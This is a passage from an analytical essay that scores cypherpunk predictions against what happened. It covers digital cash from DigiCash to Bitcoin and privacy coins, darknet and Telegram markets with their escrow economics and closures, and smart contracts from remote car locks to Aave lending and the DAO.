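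The blind signature doesn't stop a customer from copying a coin and sending it to two shops, however. To prevent this, the system needs a bank that keeps a list of spent coins, and each shop checks with the bank before handing over the goods. May compared the arrangement to cash in a train station locker, where the first person to arrive with the right number takes the money. The bank also gives the coin its value, because the coin is a claim on money in an account.

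Chaum and two colleagues also designed a version that did not need an immediate check. It revealed the owner's identity only if they spent a coin twice. May called this "a very broken idea". It required proof of identity and a legal system to pursue cheats, and he thought a dishonest payer could use it to frame an innocent person for spending a coin twice.

Chaum's cash also protected the recipient's privacy much less than the payer's. In July 1995 he told Congress that privacy in his system was "one way", so a payer could always prove who had taken the money, and an extortionist or black-market seller would be "forever vulnerable" (House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, *The Future of Money*, 1995). This was a selling point for legislators, but it made the system unsuitable for much of what May had forecast. Yet in 1994 May had described Chaum's cash as fully untraceable, so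 his stricter 1997 definition should not count against the earlier forecasts.

### DigiCash

Chaum founded DigiCash in 1989 to sell the invention. Its Dutch branch started with a government contract for anonymous road tolls, and in the autumn of 1994 the company opened a public trial on the internet. Each user received $100 in play money called CyberBucks. Levy reported that one of the first places to spend it was an archive of Monty Python scripts. By June 1995, about 5,000 people were using the equivalent of $1 million in CyberBucks to deal with 50 companies, according to Holland and Cortese.

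In 1995, Mark Twain Bank in St. Louis began to issue Chaum's cash in dollars. Hughes had thought it very unlikely that an American bank would be first, and was proved wrong within about a year. But the system attracted only about 5,000 users and 300 merchants. Deutsche Bank, Credit Suisse and several others licensed the technology but never offered it widely. Talks with Microsoft and Visa produced no deal, and DigiCash filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

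Some people blamed Chaum. A former employee told Levy in 1994 that companies had wanted to buy Chaum's patents but that he had asked for too much control. The same person thought the larger problem was that banks and shops wanted something fast, cheap and easy to use rather than privacy. Chaum said in 1999 that as the web grew, its users became less sophisticated, and it was hard to explain to them why privacy mattered.

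If anonymity had been the main obstacle, traceable electronic cash should have done well. Banks and card companies invested heavily in it. Visa planned to hand out a million stored-value cards at the 1996 Olympics in Atlanta, and a company owned by five large American banks prepared a trial with 50,000 cards in Delaware. Mondex, a British scheme that advertised some anonymity, had signed up 40,000 people in Swindon. None of these became a common way to pay. A *New York Times* article of September 1994, reprinted by the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services, already gave a likely reason. Analysts doubted that banks could persuade people to carry another card when they were increasingly using credit cards for small purchases. Unlike a dislike of privacy, the lack of any pressing need explains why both anonymous and traceable cash failed.

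### Money without an issuer

DigiCash's bankruptcy showed that money issued by a company can disappear when the company fails. Regulators can also close the company down. This dependence on an issuer mattered more to cypherpunks than to ordinary customers. Dai's b-money, announced the same year, did not need a company to issue it.

In Dai's first version, everybody keeps a copy of all the accounts, listed by public key instead of name. To pay someone, a person signs and broadcasts a message that moves money from one key to another, and everyone updates their copy. People create new money by solving a computing problem that takes a known amount of work. Nobody needs to keep a secret list of spent coins, since everyone can see whether a payer still has the money.

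The weak point is keeping the copies identical. A dishonest payer could send one message to half the network and a conflicting message to the other half. Dai assumed a broadcast channel that reached everybody at the same time and couldn't be jammed, and admitted that this was impractical. A second version had a group of servers keep the accounts, so users had to trust the servers to some extent.

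Bitcoin solved the problem with a competition. Its inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, published the design in late 2008 and started the network in January 2009. Computers called miners collect recent payments into a block and race to find a number that makes the block pass a mathematical test. Finding one takes a huge number of guesses, but checking it is easy, so the number serves as proof of work. About every ten minutes, a winner adds its block to the chain of earlier blocks and receives new coins. If two versions of the chain exist, everyone follows the one with the most work. To reverse a payment, someone has to redo the work on its block and every later one, faster than all the honest miners together.

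A payment therefore becomes safer as more blocks follow it. According to *The Gaslit Asset Class* (Rosenthal, 2025), a skeptical talk by a retired software engineer, Nakamoto's rule was to wait for five more blocks, which takes about an hour in total. The rule was based on the assumption that no attacker had more than 10 percent of the computing power. Against an attacker with 30 percent, the wait would be about four hours. Large mining pools also brought back some of the need for trust that the design was meant to remove. On June 13, 2014, a single pool controlled 51 percent of Bitcoin's mining.

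### How investigators trace payments

Chaum's bank has a list of spent coins but can't connect them to withdrawals. Bitcoin makes the whole record public and connects every payment to the ones before it. The only privacy protection is that the record contains addresses, which are strings of characters derived from public keys, instead of names. Nakamoto recommended using a new address for each payment but warned that some links between addresses were unavoidable.

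Meiklejohn and colleagues showed how much those links reveal in *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (2013). A payer often has to combine coins from several addresses, as someone might combine two five-dollar bills to pay eight dollars. Normally only a person with the keys to all those addresses can do this, so the researchers inferred that the addresses probably belong to the same owner. They also looked for change. If a payment goes to two addresses and one has never appeared before, the payer's wallet software may well have sent the leftover money to the new one.

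These two rules sorted millions of addresses into groups but did not identify the owners. The researchers therefore made 344 transactions of their own with exchanges, shops, gambling sites and other services. Each transaction revealed an address that belonged to a known business, and therefore the owner of the whole group. This let them put names to more than a million addresses. They could not name ordinary users, but they could follow stolen coins to exchanges, where police with a court order can ask for the customer's identity.

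Even Bitcoin's earliest users left traces. Blackburn and colleagues (2022), in a paper that Rosenthal cites, used patterns from the mining software to group early addresses by owner. They concluded that just 64 people or groups mined most of the bitcoin created between the launch and February 2011, when one bitcoin first reached one dollar.

Both methods rely on guesses about behavior that can be wrong. For example, several people can deliberately combine their coins in one payment, which makes them look like a single owner. But a user's mistake stays in the public record permanently, where anyone can find it years later with a better method, a risk that DigiCash customers never faced.

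### Why it took so long

By September 1994 May was already asking why so little had happened. May gave several reasons, and three of them fit digital cash especially well:

- The protocols were hard. Hughes wrote a simple remailer in a matter of days, but digital cash involves several parties, delays and many ways to cheat.
- There was no shared standard. Encryption programs and remailers all worked on plain text, which every computer could handle. Nothing similar existed for money.
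- Nobody was paying for the work. The cypherpunks were volunteers without company backing, while much of the software business consisted of making deals and negotiating standards.

He also blamed the law and the lack of anything to buy. Members of the list had tried a program called Magic Money but hardly used it. May had paid dollars for "thornes", the currency of an exchange run by the Extropians, but there was too little trade for them to be useful to him.

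These reasons explain well why versions with a bank stayed small, but not fully why a version without one took so long, since most of the parts existed early. As Rosenthal points out, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta had worked out how to chain records together by 1991, and Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor published proof of work in 1992. In his view, Nakamoto's only major innovation was the rule for choosing between competing chains. He has good reason to play down Bitcoin's originality, since he and his colleagues had built a system to preserve academic journals. Like Bitcoin, it was peer-to-peer and used proof of work for security, and it won an award five years before Nakamoto's paper.

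That system is also strong evidence against the manifesto's emphasis on faster hardware. Ordinary machines could run a network of this general kind by 2003, so slow hardware can't explain the last five years of the delay, and probably doesn't explain the years just before 2003 either. The missing piece until 2008 was a workable way for strangers to agree on the order of payments.

Bitcoin also removed two of the obstacles on May's list, which may be why it spread when earlier designs did not. Miners earned new coins, so people had a reason to run the system before anyone accepted the money. Nakamoto released a complete program, so users who ran it followed the same standard without negotiating one. Things to buy with bitcoin came later, partly from darknet markets.

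The law probably mattered too. E-gold, an American company that let customers pay each other in claims on gold, started in 1996 and grew to millions of accounts. Prosecutors charged it with money laundering in 2007, and it pleaded guilty the next year. May had warned in 1994 that the authorities could close a digital bank "forthwith", but Bitcoin had no company for them to close.

In the meantime, the opportunity for digital cash had shrunk. Szabo warned in August 1993 that it would not become part of internet commerce unless people deployed it soon, "theoretical flaws and all". Credit cards became established online first. In July 1995 the head of CyberCash, a rival of DigiCash, told the House Committee on Banking and Financial Services that his company preferred to bring existing credit cards and checks to the internet because people already trusted them. By 2009 most online shoppers had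 no payment problem for Bitcoin to solve.

### Digital cash in 2025 and 2026

Few people use cryptocurrency to pay for things. In the Federal Reserve's yearly survey of American households, roughly 1 to 3 percent of adults used it for a purchase or to send money in each year from 2021 to 2024, while several times as many held it as an investment. Ordinary cash has lost most of its share of payments. People in the United States used it for 80 percent of transactions in 1994, according to the *New York Times* article, and for about 14 percent of consumer payments in 2024, according to another Federal Reserve survey. The two figures come from different methods, but the decline is clear. Nearly all of what cash lost went to cards and bank transfers, which leave a record.

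The most widely used digital money outside the banks is now the stablecoin, a token whose issuer promises to exchange it for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar. About $300 billion worth was in circulation by late 2025. *Decrypting Crypto* (Reuter 2025), an International Monetary Fund working paper, analyzed $2 trillion of stablecoin transactions from 2024. The flows were largest relative to the size of the economy in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Much of the total was trading in other cryptocurrencies, so it doesn't measure spending in shops.

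Stablecoins reverse the cypherpunks' design in two ways. They have an issuer again, and most move on ledgers that anyone can inspect. The GENIUS Act, which became American law in July 2025 and takes effect by January 2027, requires issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets for each dollar they issue. Issuers must also follow anti-money-laundering rules and be able to freeze coins under a lawful order. Chaum's bank could refuse a coin that someone had already spent, but it could not pick out and freeze a particular customer's coins.

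The closest thing to May's "true" digital cash is a privacy coin, a cryptocurrency that hides the details of payments on its ledger. Monero, launched in 2014, mixes the coin someone is spending with decoys from other people's past payments. It also hides the amount and the recipient's address. Zcash, launched in 2016, proves mathematically that a payment is valid without revealing who paid whom or how much, although users can choose to pay openly.

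Early Monero payments were much easier to trace than they looked. *An Empirical Analysis of Traceability in the Monero Blockchain* (Möser et al., 2018) identified the real coin by elimination in about 62 percent of the cases where a payer had used decoys. Many early users had chosen no decoys, so their coins were visibly spent and could be ruled out wherever they appeared as decoys in other payments. Guessing that the newest coin was the real one worked about 80 percent of the time. Monero's developers have since made decoys compulsory and improved how the software picks them, so these percentages don't apply to recent payments.

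Governments have made privacy coins hard to use without banning them outright. Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, dropped Monero in February 2024, and from July 2027 European Union law will forbid exchanges from handling such coins for their customers. Small networks are also easier to attack. Rosenthal describes how a company called Qubic tried to gain a majority of Monero's computing power in August 2025 by offering miners rewards to join it.

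Hughes predicted that anonymous money would cost an extra 1 to 3 percent in a settled market. That forecast remains open because anonymous money has never had a settled market. Rosenthal estimates that the full cost of a Bitcoin payment, including the new coins that go to miners, is usually 0.6 to 0.8 percent of the payment's value, but Bitcoin isn't anonymous.

### The four scores

| | Money without a bank | Money untraceable on both sides |
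|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 2 | 1 |
| Timing | About 10 years late | About 16 years late |
| Mechanism | 0 for May and Chaum, 1 for Dai | 0 |
| Consequence | 0 | 0 |

The cypherpunks were clearly right that people who have never met would be able to pay each other without a bank. Bitcoin has made this possible for well over a decade. Their forecast of untraceable money gets a 1 because privacy coins exist and work reasonably well, but researchers have broken the privacy of many past payments and few people can easily buy or spend the coins.

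The deadline, taken from May's manifesto, is the summer of 1998. The forecast was of something unstoppable, so the dates that count are January 2009 for Bitcoin and April 2014 for Monero. Mark Twain Bank offered DigiCash's system three years before the deadline, but I don't count it because a single bankruptcy was enough to stop DigiCash.

**Mechanism.** Chaum relied on blind signatures and banks, and none of the systems that lasted on a large scale uses both. May also thought of digital cash as a claim on money in a bank, and wrote in 1994 that it appeared no one could make a digital coin that stood on its own. His manifesto scored a 1 overall for citing faster hardware, but hardware was not what digital cash lacked. Dai came much closer, with public accounts, signed broadcasts and money made by computation, and missed only the method of agreement. He loses that credit in the second column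 because b-money relied on pseudonyms for privacy, and the tracing of Bitcoin showed that pseudonyms give little protection when every payment is public.

The cypherpunks expected digital cash to keep everyday payments private. Hughes also told Holland and Cortese that the retail banking market would collapse and give way to global competition. Neither happened, and ordinary payments are now more traceable than they were in 1994. The predicted effects on illegal trade and taxation are not counted here because they belong to other groups of forecasts and would be counted twice.

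May did foresee the actual result, but in a bracketed remark marked as speculation. He wrote in 1994 that smart cards would replace cash, "probably not of the anonymous sort we favor". Further on, he guessed that most Americans and Europeans were so used to cards that they would accept the end of cash willingly, even eagerly. Cash is still legal, but otherwise this describes payments today better than anything in his manifesto.

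## Anonymous markets

In 1993, May launched BlackNet, an experimental market where people could trade secrets without being able to identify one another. By his account, it lacked only untraceable payment. Bitcoin provided a rough substitute in 2009, and a large anonymous market opened two years later. That market sold mostly drugs, whereas May's main example had been information, so the two kinds of trade need separate scores.

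### BlackNet

BlackNet (1994), an announcement that was circulating in February 1994, read like a company's advertisement. It asked for trade secrets, merger rumors, methods of drug design and plans for new products, "from children's toys to cruise missiles". A seller encrypted an offer with BlackNet's public key, included a new public key for the reply, and sent the message through remailers to a public forum. BlackNet replied in the same forum, using the seller's new key. Sellers could take payment as a bank deposit, as cash in the mail, or in "CryptoCredits", which they could spend on other secrets.

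May soon admitted that he was behind BlackNet, which he described as "an example of what could be done" (May 1998, *BlackNet*). Oak Ridge, an American nuclear laboratory, told its employees to report any contact with BlackNet. Someone offered May information about the CIA's interest in African diplomats, but he said nobody ever used BlackNet for espionage. BlackNet therefore showed that strangers could exchange messages this way, but not that they would complete a trade.

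The forecasts went much further. May (1993) expected similar channels to lead to offshore data havens and stores of stolen software. His 1997 paper on BlackNet listed company and military secrets, medical and credit records, pornography and banned religious writings as things people could trade. He wrote that anyone with a view of a harbor could sell reports of ship movements, and that extortionists could threaten people from a home computer and collect untraceable cash. He expected boom markets "in information of all kinds".

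May thought the first users would be people at the margins of the law, because they had the most to gain and were used to taking risks. He was right. Digital cash had failed with ordinary shoppers, who already had credit cards, but a drug dealer can't accept a credit card safely.

### What keeps an escrow agent honest

A buyer who pays a stranger in untraceable money can't get it back. In *The Cyphernomicon*, May proposed an escrow agent, "Esther", who holds the payment until the goods arrive. Esther is untraceable too, so the buyer and seller need a reason to trust her. May answered that she earns her living from her reputation. She profits more from honesty as long as her reputation is worth more than she would gain by cheating on a few trades. She also can't tell which customers are testing her.

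Suppose Esther handles 1,000 trades a month at $100 each and charges 5 percent, so she earns $5,000 a month. Stealing one payment would gain her $100. But if she expects to stay in business for two more years, her reputation is worth $120,000 to her, ignoring costs and interest.

But Esther holds many payments at once. If each trade takes half a month, she has about $50,000 of other people's money on any given day. That is still less than $120,000, so she stays honest. But if she decides to retire in six months, she has only $30,000 in fees left to earn, and stealing the deposits pays better.

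In general, honesty pays if

*c* × *N* > *t*

where *c* is the fee as a share of the price, *N* is the number of months the agent expects to stay in business, and *t* is the number of months each payment spends in escrow. The volume of sales doesn't appear, because it increases the deposits and the future fees in the same proportion. A bigger market is therefore no safer than a small one. Esther needs to expect at least 0.5 / 0.05, or ten, more months of business.

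Police pressure makes this worse. If Esther sees a 10 percent chance each month that someone will shut her down, she can expect about ten more months, which is the break-even point. Any higher risk gives her a reason to steal the deposits first. Real operators also consider their conscience and the extra prison time, so the formula shows only the direction of the incentives.

May's condition was correct as worded, since he applied it to a "small set of transactions". It doesn't cover what people now call an exit scam, in which an agent takes everything at once and leaves. As a partial remedy, he suggested using several agents and requiring some minimum number of them to approve each payment.

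### Silk Road

Silk Road opened in February 2011, about 23 years after the manifesto. Its founder, Ross Ulbricht, ran it under the name Dread Pirate Roberts. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) describes how the site worked and estimates its sales. A buyer paid the site in bitcoin, the seller mailed the goods, and the site released the money when the buyer confirmed delivery. The buyer then rated the seller from one to five. Since the site required a rating for each purchase, Christin could estimate sales by counting ratings and multiplying by the price.

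He found 24,385 different items for sale over almost six months in 2012. Drugs made up 16 of the 20 largest categories. Sales came to about $1.22 million a month, of which the operators kept about $92,000. Sales grew quickly, to an estimated $300,000 or so a day in 2013 (Soska and Christin, 2015, *Measuring the Longitudinal Evolution of the Online Anonymous Marketplace Ecosystem*). At Ulbricht's trial, prosecutors put total sales over the site's life at $214 million.

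Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, argues in *Silk Road 1* that most of the site's design could have come from *The Cyphernomicon*. Traders used pseudonyms and encrypted messages, the site held payments in escrow, and new sellers had to put down a deposit. The resemblance is close, but eBay had already made ratings familiar, and Christin compared Silk Road's sliding scale of fees to eBay's. May deserves credit for foreseeing that these tools would be enough for illegal trade, whether or not Ulbricht got them from him.

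Anonymous markets worked surprisingly well. Buyers on Silk Road gave 97.8 percent of purchases four or five stars. That is weak evidence by itself, because more than 99 percent of ratings in one study of eBay were also positive, and Silk Road recorded no ratings for trades that bypassed escrow. Laboratory tests provide better evidence. In a warrant request that Branwen cites, the FBI reported results for 56 of the drug samples that agents had bought on the site, and 54 contained the advertised drug at high purity.

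Ulbricht also behaved as May's condition predicts. His average fee was 7.4 percent. Assuming payments spent two weeks in escrow, he would earn more from fees than from stealing the deposits if he expected more than about seven more months of business. He ran the site for 32 months without stealing them.

The sellers were a greater risk. Those with a good record could ask buyers to release the money before delivery, and about 11 percent of the ratings mentioned this. Few of those buyers complained, but many had left their rating before the package was due. In April 2012 a trusted seller offered unusually low prices during a site-wide sale, collected more than $50,000 in advance and disappeared. Buyers had trusted a pseudonym with more money than its reputation was worth, which Branwen points out is the danger May had described.

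### Tor instead of remailers

Shopping on BlackNet would have been slow and inconvenient, because remailers carried individual messages, often with long delays, and a customer had to search a public forum for the reply. Silk Road ran on Tor, free software that sends live internet traffic through a series of volunteers' computers, using the same layered encryption as chained remailers. A visitor and a hidden website each connect to a meeting point through their own chain of these computers, so neither learns where the other is.

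A remailer can hold messages back and send them out in a different order, but Tor has to pass traffic on almost immediately, so someone who watches both ends of a connection can match the two by their timing.

Tor grew out of work at the US Naval Research Laboratory, although its layered encryption comes from Chaum's 1981 paper. May's manifesto had forecast "extensive re-routing of encrypted packets", which describes Tor better than it describes anything the cypherpunks were running in 1993. May therefore deserves most of the credit for forecasting this part of the mechanism. Bitcoin replaced Chaum's blinded cash, but investigators can trace it, so Silk Road sent payments through a series of single-use addresses to make them harder to follow.

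In 1997 May wrote that the chances of getting caught were "nearly zero". The police caught Ulbricht, who ran Silk Road, largely through his own mistakes. A tax investigator found an early post promoting the site and saw that the same user had given Ulbricht's personal email address in another post. An undercover agent had also taken over a staff member's account. Ulbricht was arrested in October 2013 and later sentenced to life in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

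May underestimated how useful pseudonyms would be to the police. Undercover agents were among the staff who set up Silk Road 2.0 a month after the first site closed. In 2017 Dutch police secretly ran another market, Hansa, for almost a month and collected its users' passwords and addresses.

### How the markets ended

Soska and Christin collected data from 35 markets between 2011 and 2015. Of these, 14 closed in what looked like theft by their owners, police seized seven, and six shut down voluntarily. The other eight had no recorded closure. Apparent theft was the most common ending, although half of the 14 had sales that were too small or too hard to measure.

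In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, one of the largest markets at the time, left with up to $12 million of their customers' bitcoin, according to Drug Trends' *Drugs & The Internet*, an Australian research bulletin. Evolution had claimed to offer a version of May's remedy, in which the buyer, the seller and the market each hold a key. Any two keys can release a payment, so the market can't take it alone. But Soska and Christin report that Evolution's version did not work as intended and that few people used it. May had identified the problem and a solution, but he didn't foresee that customers would find the solution too much trouble.

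Police, prosecutors and researchers have published figures for some of the best-known markets:

| Market | Open | Total sales | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | 2011–2013 | $214 million | Police seizure |
| Evolution | 2014–2015 | No reliable total | Exit scam |
| AlphaBay | 2014–2017 | About $1 billion | Police seizure |
| Hydra (Russian-language) | 2015–2022 | About $5.2 billion | Police seizure |
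| Incognito | 2020–2024 | More than $100 million | Exit scam, then the operator's arrest |
| Archetyp | 2020–2025 | At least €250 million | Police seizure |

At first the trade recovered quickly from closures. By late January 2014, less than four months after the police closed Silk Road, total sales were far above their earlier level. A large police operation that November closed Silk Road 2.0 and several smaller markets, but within weeks sales were back to more than half their previous level. The closure of AlphaBay and Hansa in July 2017 did more damage. *Does Shutting Down Dark Web Markets Kill People?* (Stanley 2026) found that payments to darknet markets fell by about 60 percent.

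Sellers survived these closures better than markets did, partly because they could take their reputations with them. Soska and Christin found 29,258 seller names across the markets and traced them to about 9,400 sellers, in some cases by matching a PGP key that appeared under several names. May had expected public keys to work this way. Still, few sellers had much of a reputation to protect. Half were active for 220 days or less, and about 70 percent sold less than $1,000 worth of goods. The top 1 percent made just over half of all sales.

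Hydra matched another of May's ideas. In 1994 he noted that encryption would suit drug distribution through small cells and "dead drops", hiding places where one person leaves something for another to collect. Hydra's couriers hid drugs in parks and stairwells, and buyers received the location after paying. But May's remark was one line in a very long document. He put more weight on black markets in goods that could be sent over a network, while the fastest-growing trade was in goods that had to be mailed.

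### Markets in information

Drug markets are a poor test of May's forecast about information. Digital goods made up only 1.1 percent of the items on Silk Road, but the site banned stolen data, so people selling it went elsewhere.

People had begun selling stolen personal data online years earlier. Shadowcrew, a website that opened in 2002, had about 4,000 members who traded stolen card numbers and forged documents under pseudonyms. New sellers could advertise only after reviewers had tested their goods. Members paid through e-gold and money transfers, so the trade didn't need untraceable cash. The US Secret Service recruited one of the site's leaders as an informant and made a series of arrests in October 2004.

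The trade has since grown much larger. Genesis Market, which police seized in April 2023, had offered logins and other data from more than 1.5 million infected computers.

Company and state secrets have proved much harder to sell. Card numbers are cheap and nearly interchangeable, and a buyer can test ten before ordering a thousand. A buyer can't judge a secret without seeing it, and after seeing it has no reason to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962. Escrow solves it only if the escrow agent can tell whether, for example, a missile design is genuine. The seller can also sell the same secret to someone else.

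The closest thing to a real BlackNet sale came in August 2016, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers offered to auction hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, with payment in bitcoin. By the following January the group had received about 10 bitcoin, then worth less than $10,000. In April 2017 it released many of the tools for free, and a month later the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers around the world. The tools were valuable, but bidders had little reason to trust the seller.

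Leakers have mostly given secrets away. Julian Assange, who had been on the cypherpunks' mailing list, launched WikiLeaks in 2006 to publish documents from anonymous sources. In 2008 WikiLeaks tried to auction early access to a Venezuelan official's emails, but the auction failed. Chelsea Manning and Edward Snowden, who made the best-known leaks of American secrets since then, did not ask for money. May was right that governments would find secrets harder to keep, but wrong to expect a market to be the main reason.

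May had also forecast that spies would stop leaving messages "in Coke cans at the bases of trees". Jonathan Toebbe, an engineer for the US Navy, tried to sell submarine secrets much as May had described, with encrypted email and payment in Monero. His buyer was the FBI, which persuaded him to use a physical dead drop, and in 2021 he left a memory card inside a peanut butter sandwich. A seller who can't identify the buyer may, like Toebbe, be dealing with the police. Cases like this can't show how common the trade is, because successful sales may remain unknown.

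Extortion avoids Arrow's problem because the victims already know what their own files are worth. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt an organization's files and demand payment for the key. Many also steal copies and threaten to publish them. May's 1997 account of extortion from a home computer was quite close to this, although he didn't mention encrypting the victim's files, which the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung had described in 1996. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted about $1.25 billion in ransomware payments in 2023 and roughly $800 million to $900 million in each of the next two years.

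May thought this kind of extortion would be "almost unstoppable" when the money is collected, which is when police usually intervene. That is mostly true, but after the Colonial Pipeline attack in 2021, for example, the US Justice Department recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoin the company had paid.

Trust is a problem for extortionists too. In early 2024 the group ALPHV received $22 million after an attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical payments. Its leaders reportedly kept the whole sum, including the share they owed the partner who carried out the attack, and shut down their site. This was an exit scam like Evolution's. Victims can't rely on the criminals' promises either. When police took over the systems of another group, LockBit, that February, they found stolen data from victims who had paid to have it deleted.

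Data havens did worst. HavenCo offered to store customers' data on a former sea fort off the English coast, beyond the reach of most governments. It opened in 2000, attracted few customers and closed in 2008. Most people with data to store could find cheaper and more reliable hosting on land.

### From darknet sites to Telegram

Darknet markets are still numerous. *What Darknet Markets Actually Look Like From the Inside* (2026), by DarkOwl, a company that sells darknet data, covers 53 markets observed between January and April 2026. DarkOwl's *Darknet Market Vendor Analysis* reports 7,314 active sellers over the same months, more than 2,000 of whom posted only one listing. Arrests also continue, and in May 2025 police forces in several countries announced the arrest of 270 sellers, buyers and administrators. Tim May's "nearly zero" was too optimistic, at least for anyone who trades on a large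 scale.

The largest illegal markets of recent years, however, have operated on Telegram, an ordinary messaging app. Huione Guarantee, a Chinese-language market linked to a Cambodian financial group, started in 2021 and hosted thousands of chat groups where merchants sold money laundering services, stolen data and equipment for online scams. Merchants left deposits with Huione, which also held buyers' payments until both sides were satisfied. Elliptic, another company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that the market and its merchants had received at least $27 billion by the time it closed in May 2025. That is more than 100 times Silk Road's total, although the figure covers everything that reached their digital wallets, so it isn't a precise measure of sales.

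These markets center on an escrow agent like May's Esther, and Huione's even had "Guarantee" in its name. But Esther was supposed to be untraceable, while people trusted Huione partly because they knew which company was behind it. Its customers mostly paid in a stablecoin that the issuer can freeze. Huione lasted as long as it did mainly because the authorities in the country where it operated left it alone. May had discussed basing a business wherever the law is most convenient, or "regulatory arbitrage", in 1997, but he expected encryption to make a market's physical location irrelevant.

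Depending on a company also made these markets easy to disrupt. Huione closed after Telegram banned thousands of its accounts. Merchants then moved to similar markets and the trade continued, as it had after Silk Road closed. By late 2025 the two largest markets, Tudou Guarantee and Xinbi Guarantee, together handled close to $2 billion a month, according to Elliptic. Tudou began to wind down in January 2026.

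### Scores for goods, data and secrets

| | Illegal goods and services | Stolen personal data | Company and state secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Timing | About 13 years late | About 4 years late | Not scored |
| Mechanism | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Consequence | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Timing is again measured from the manifesto's deadline, the summer of 1998, to the opening of Silk Road and Shadowcrew. Company and state secrets get a 1 for outcome because people have tried to sell them anonymously and ransomware groups earn money from them, but no lasting market like BlackNet has appeared. Their timing can't be scored because there is no starting date for such a market.

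For illegal goods, May was right about pseudonyms, ratings, escrow and re-routed messages. The payment method doesn't count against him because the score for digital cash already covers it. He loses a point because reputation often failed to stop operators from stealing deposits. The trade in personal data also gets a 1, since it relied on pseudonyms and on tested sellers but grew up without the strong anonymity he thought it would need. The mechanism for secrets scores 0 because May expected rival companies and governments to buy them, but leakers gave them away and extortionists sold them back to their owners.

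The forecast was weakest on consequences. At its peak, Silk Road sold a little over $100 million worth of goods a year worldwide. Americans alone spent about $150 billion on cannabis, cocaine, heroin and methamphetamine in 2016, according to the research organization RAND. Online markets changed how some people buy drugs but put little of the trade beyond the reach of governments. The sale of stolen personal data has had wider effects, since fraud and the precautions against it are now part of ordinary life. May had predicted larger changes than these. He expected people to trade national secrets freely and corporations to have to change their nature because they could no longer keep their own secrets.

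## Enforcement without courts or police

Escrow and reputation often failed to stop the people who ran anonymous markets from stealing deposits. The cypherpunks had two other substitutes for courts and police. Szabo proposed software that carries out agreements automatically, while May and Bell expected people to pay anonymously for private force. Someone could easily accept one forecast and reject the other, though both relied on digital cash and people still tend to discuss them together.

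### A car that enforces its own loan

Szabo defined a smart contract as "a computerized transaction protocol that executes the terms of a contract". His best-known example is a car that someone buys on credit. The car starts only after an electronic exchange with the rightful owner's key. If the owner stops paying, the software returns control of the key to the bank, which Szabo thought might be much cheaper and more effective than sending someone to repossess the car. By 1997 he had broken the design into steps:

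1. A lock admits the owner and keeps out thieves.
2. A back door admits the lender, because a good lock would otherwise stop the lender from taking the car back.
3. The back door works only after the borrower has missed payments for a set period.
4. The last payment shuts the back door permanently.

The last two steps protect the borrower because the lender can't override them. Szabo also wanted exceptions for hardship and safety, and wrote that it would be "rude" to disable a car doing 75 on the freeway.

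Lenders later built the first two steps. Since about 2000, American companies have fitted cars, mostly those of borrowers with poor credit, with remote locks that stop the engine from starting. About 2 million cars had one by 2014, according to *The New York Times*. One borrower said her car had shut down on a Las Vegas freeway, although manufacturers say the devices can't stop a moving car.

These locks have the effect that Szabo forecast, but they aren't decentralized. The lender decides when to use the lock, and a borrower who is locked out despite paying on time can only complain or sue. In 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau accused USASF Servicing of wrongly disabling cars at least 7,500 times. Many of the devices also report the car's location. Szabo warned in 1994 about this kind of "smart fine print", meaning things software does without the customer's knowledge.

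Szabo returned to remote locks on his blog, in *smart contracts expand credit* (2006). One reader refused to give a creditor the "kill-codes" to a car without getting the password to the creditor's bank account in return. Szabo agreed that lenders might abuse the power. He also worried about secret claims on the car. A lender who relies on a lock has little need to record its claim in the public register, so other lenders might accept the car as security without knowing that someone else could already take it.

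### Loans that collect themselves

Ethereum, a blockchain that started in July 2015, stores programs as well as payments. Thousands of computers run each program and check that they get the same result, so no single operator can stop it or change what it does. A program can hold money and release it only when certain conditions are met. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's main inventor, called these programs "smart contracts", a term he took from Szabo.

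Lending is the clearest success so far. On Aave, the largest service of this kind, borrowers deposit cryptocurrency as collateral and borrow less than it is worth. The program calculates a "health factor" for each borrower:

health factor = (value of collateral × liquidation threshold) / debt

The liquidation threshold is the largest share of the collateral's value that the debt may reach. Suppose the threshold is 80 percent, and someone deposits $3,000 worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, and borrows $2,000. The health factor is 80 percent of $3,000 divided by $2,000, or 1.2. If the ether falls in value to $2,400, the factor drops to 0.96. Once the factor is below 1, anyone can repay part of the loan and take collateral worth the same amount plus a bonus, often about 5 percent. A stranger who repays $1,000 gets $1,050 worth of ether. The borrower now owes $1,000 against $1,350 worth of collateral,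 and the health factor rises to 1.08.

The bonus gives strangers a reason to enforce the loan, so the lenders don't need a court and never learn the borrower's name. The program also holds the collateral, so the borrower can't pledge it to anyone else, which solves Szabo's problem of secret claims.

Automatic enforcement can go badly when prices fall fast. On March 12, 2020, ether fell more than 40 percent, and Ethereum became so congested that few people could bid in the collateral auctions held by MakerDAO, another lending service. Some bidders won collateral for nothing, and borrowers lost about $8 million worth of it. Automatic enforcement worked much better during another crash on October 10, 2025. Aave's founder reported that its programs had liquidated a record $180 million of collateral in one hour without human intervention.

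Aave had more than $20 billion in outstanding loans in late 2025. Financial programs across all blockchains held more than $150 billion in assets in October 2025 and roughly $100 billion in early 2026, after cryptocurrency prices fell. By comparison, Americans owed about $1.66 trillion in car loans.

Aave couldn't replace those car loans. Its programs can seize only what they already hold, so borrowers have to own more than they borrow, and most people who need a car loan don't. The programs also depend on a reliable source of prices from outside the blockchain. They work well for loans because they can calculate from a price whether a borrower is in default, but a dispute over whether a builder has done good work is much harder to reduce to a number.

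### The DAO theft

In the spring of 2016, more than 10,000 people put about $150 million worth of ether into the DAO (short for "decentralized autonomous organization"), an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum. The investors were to vote on which projects to support, and the program would pay out the money. Under the fund's terms, the code took priority over any description of it.

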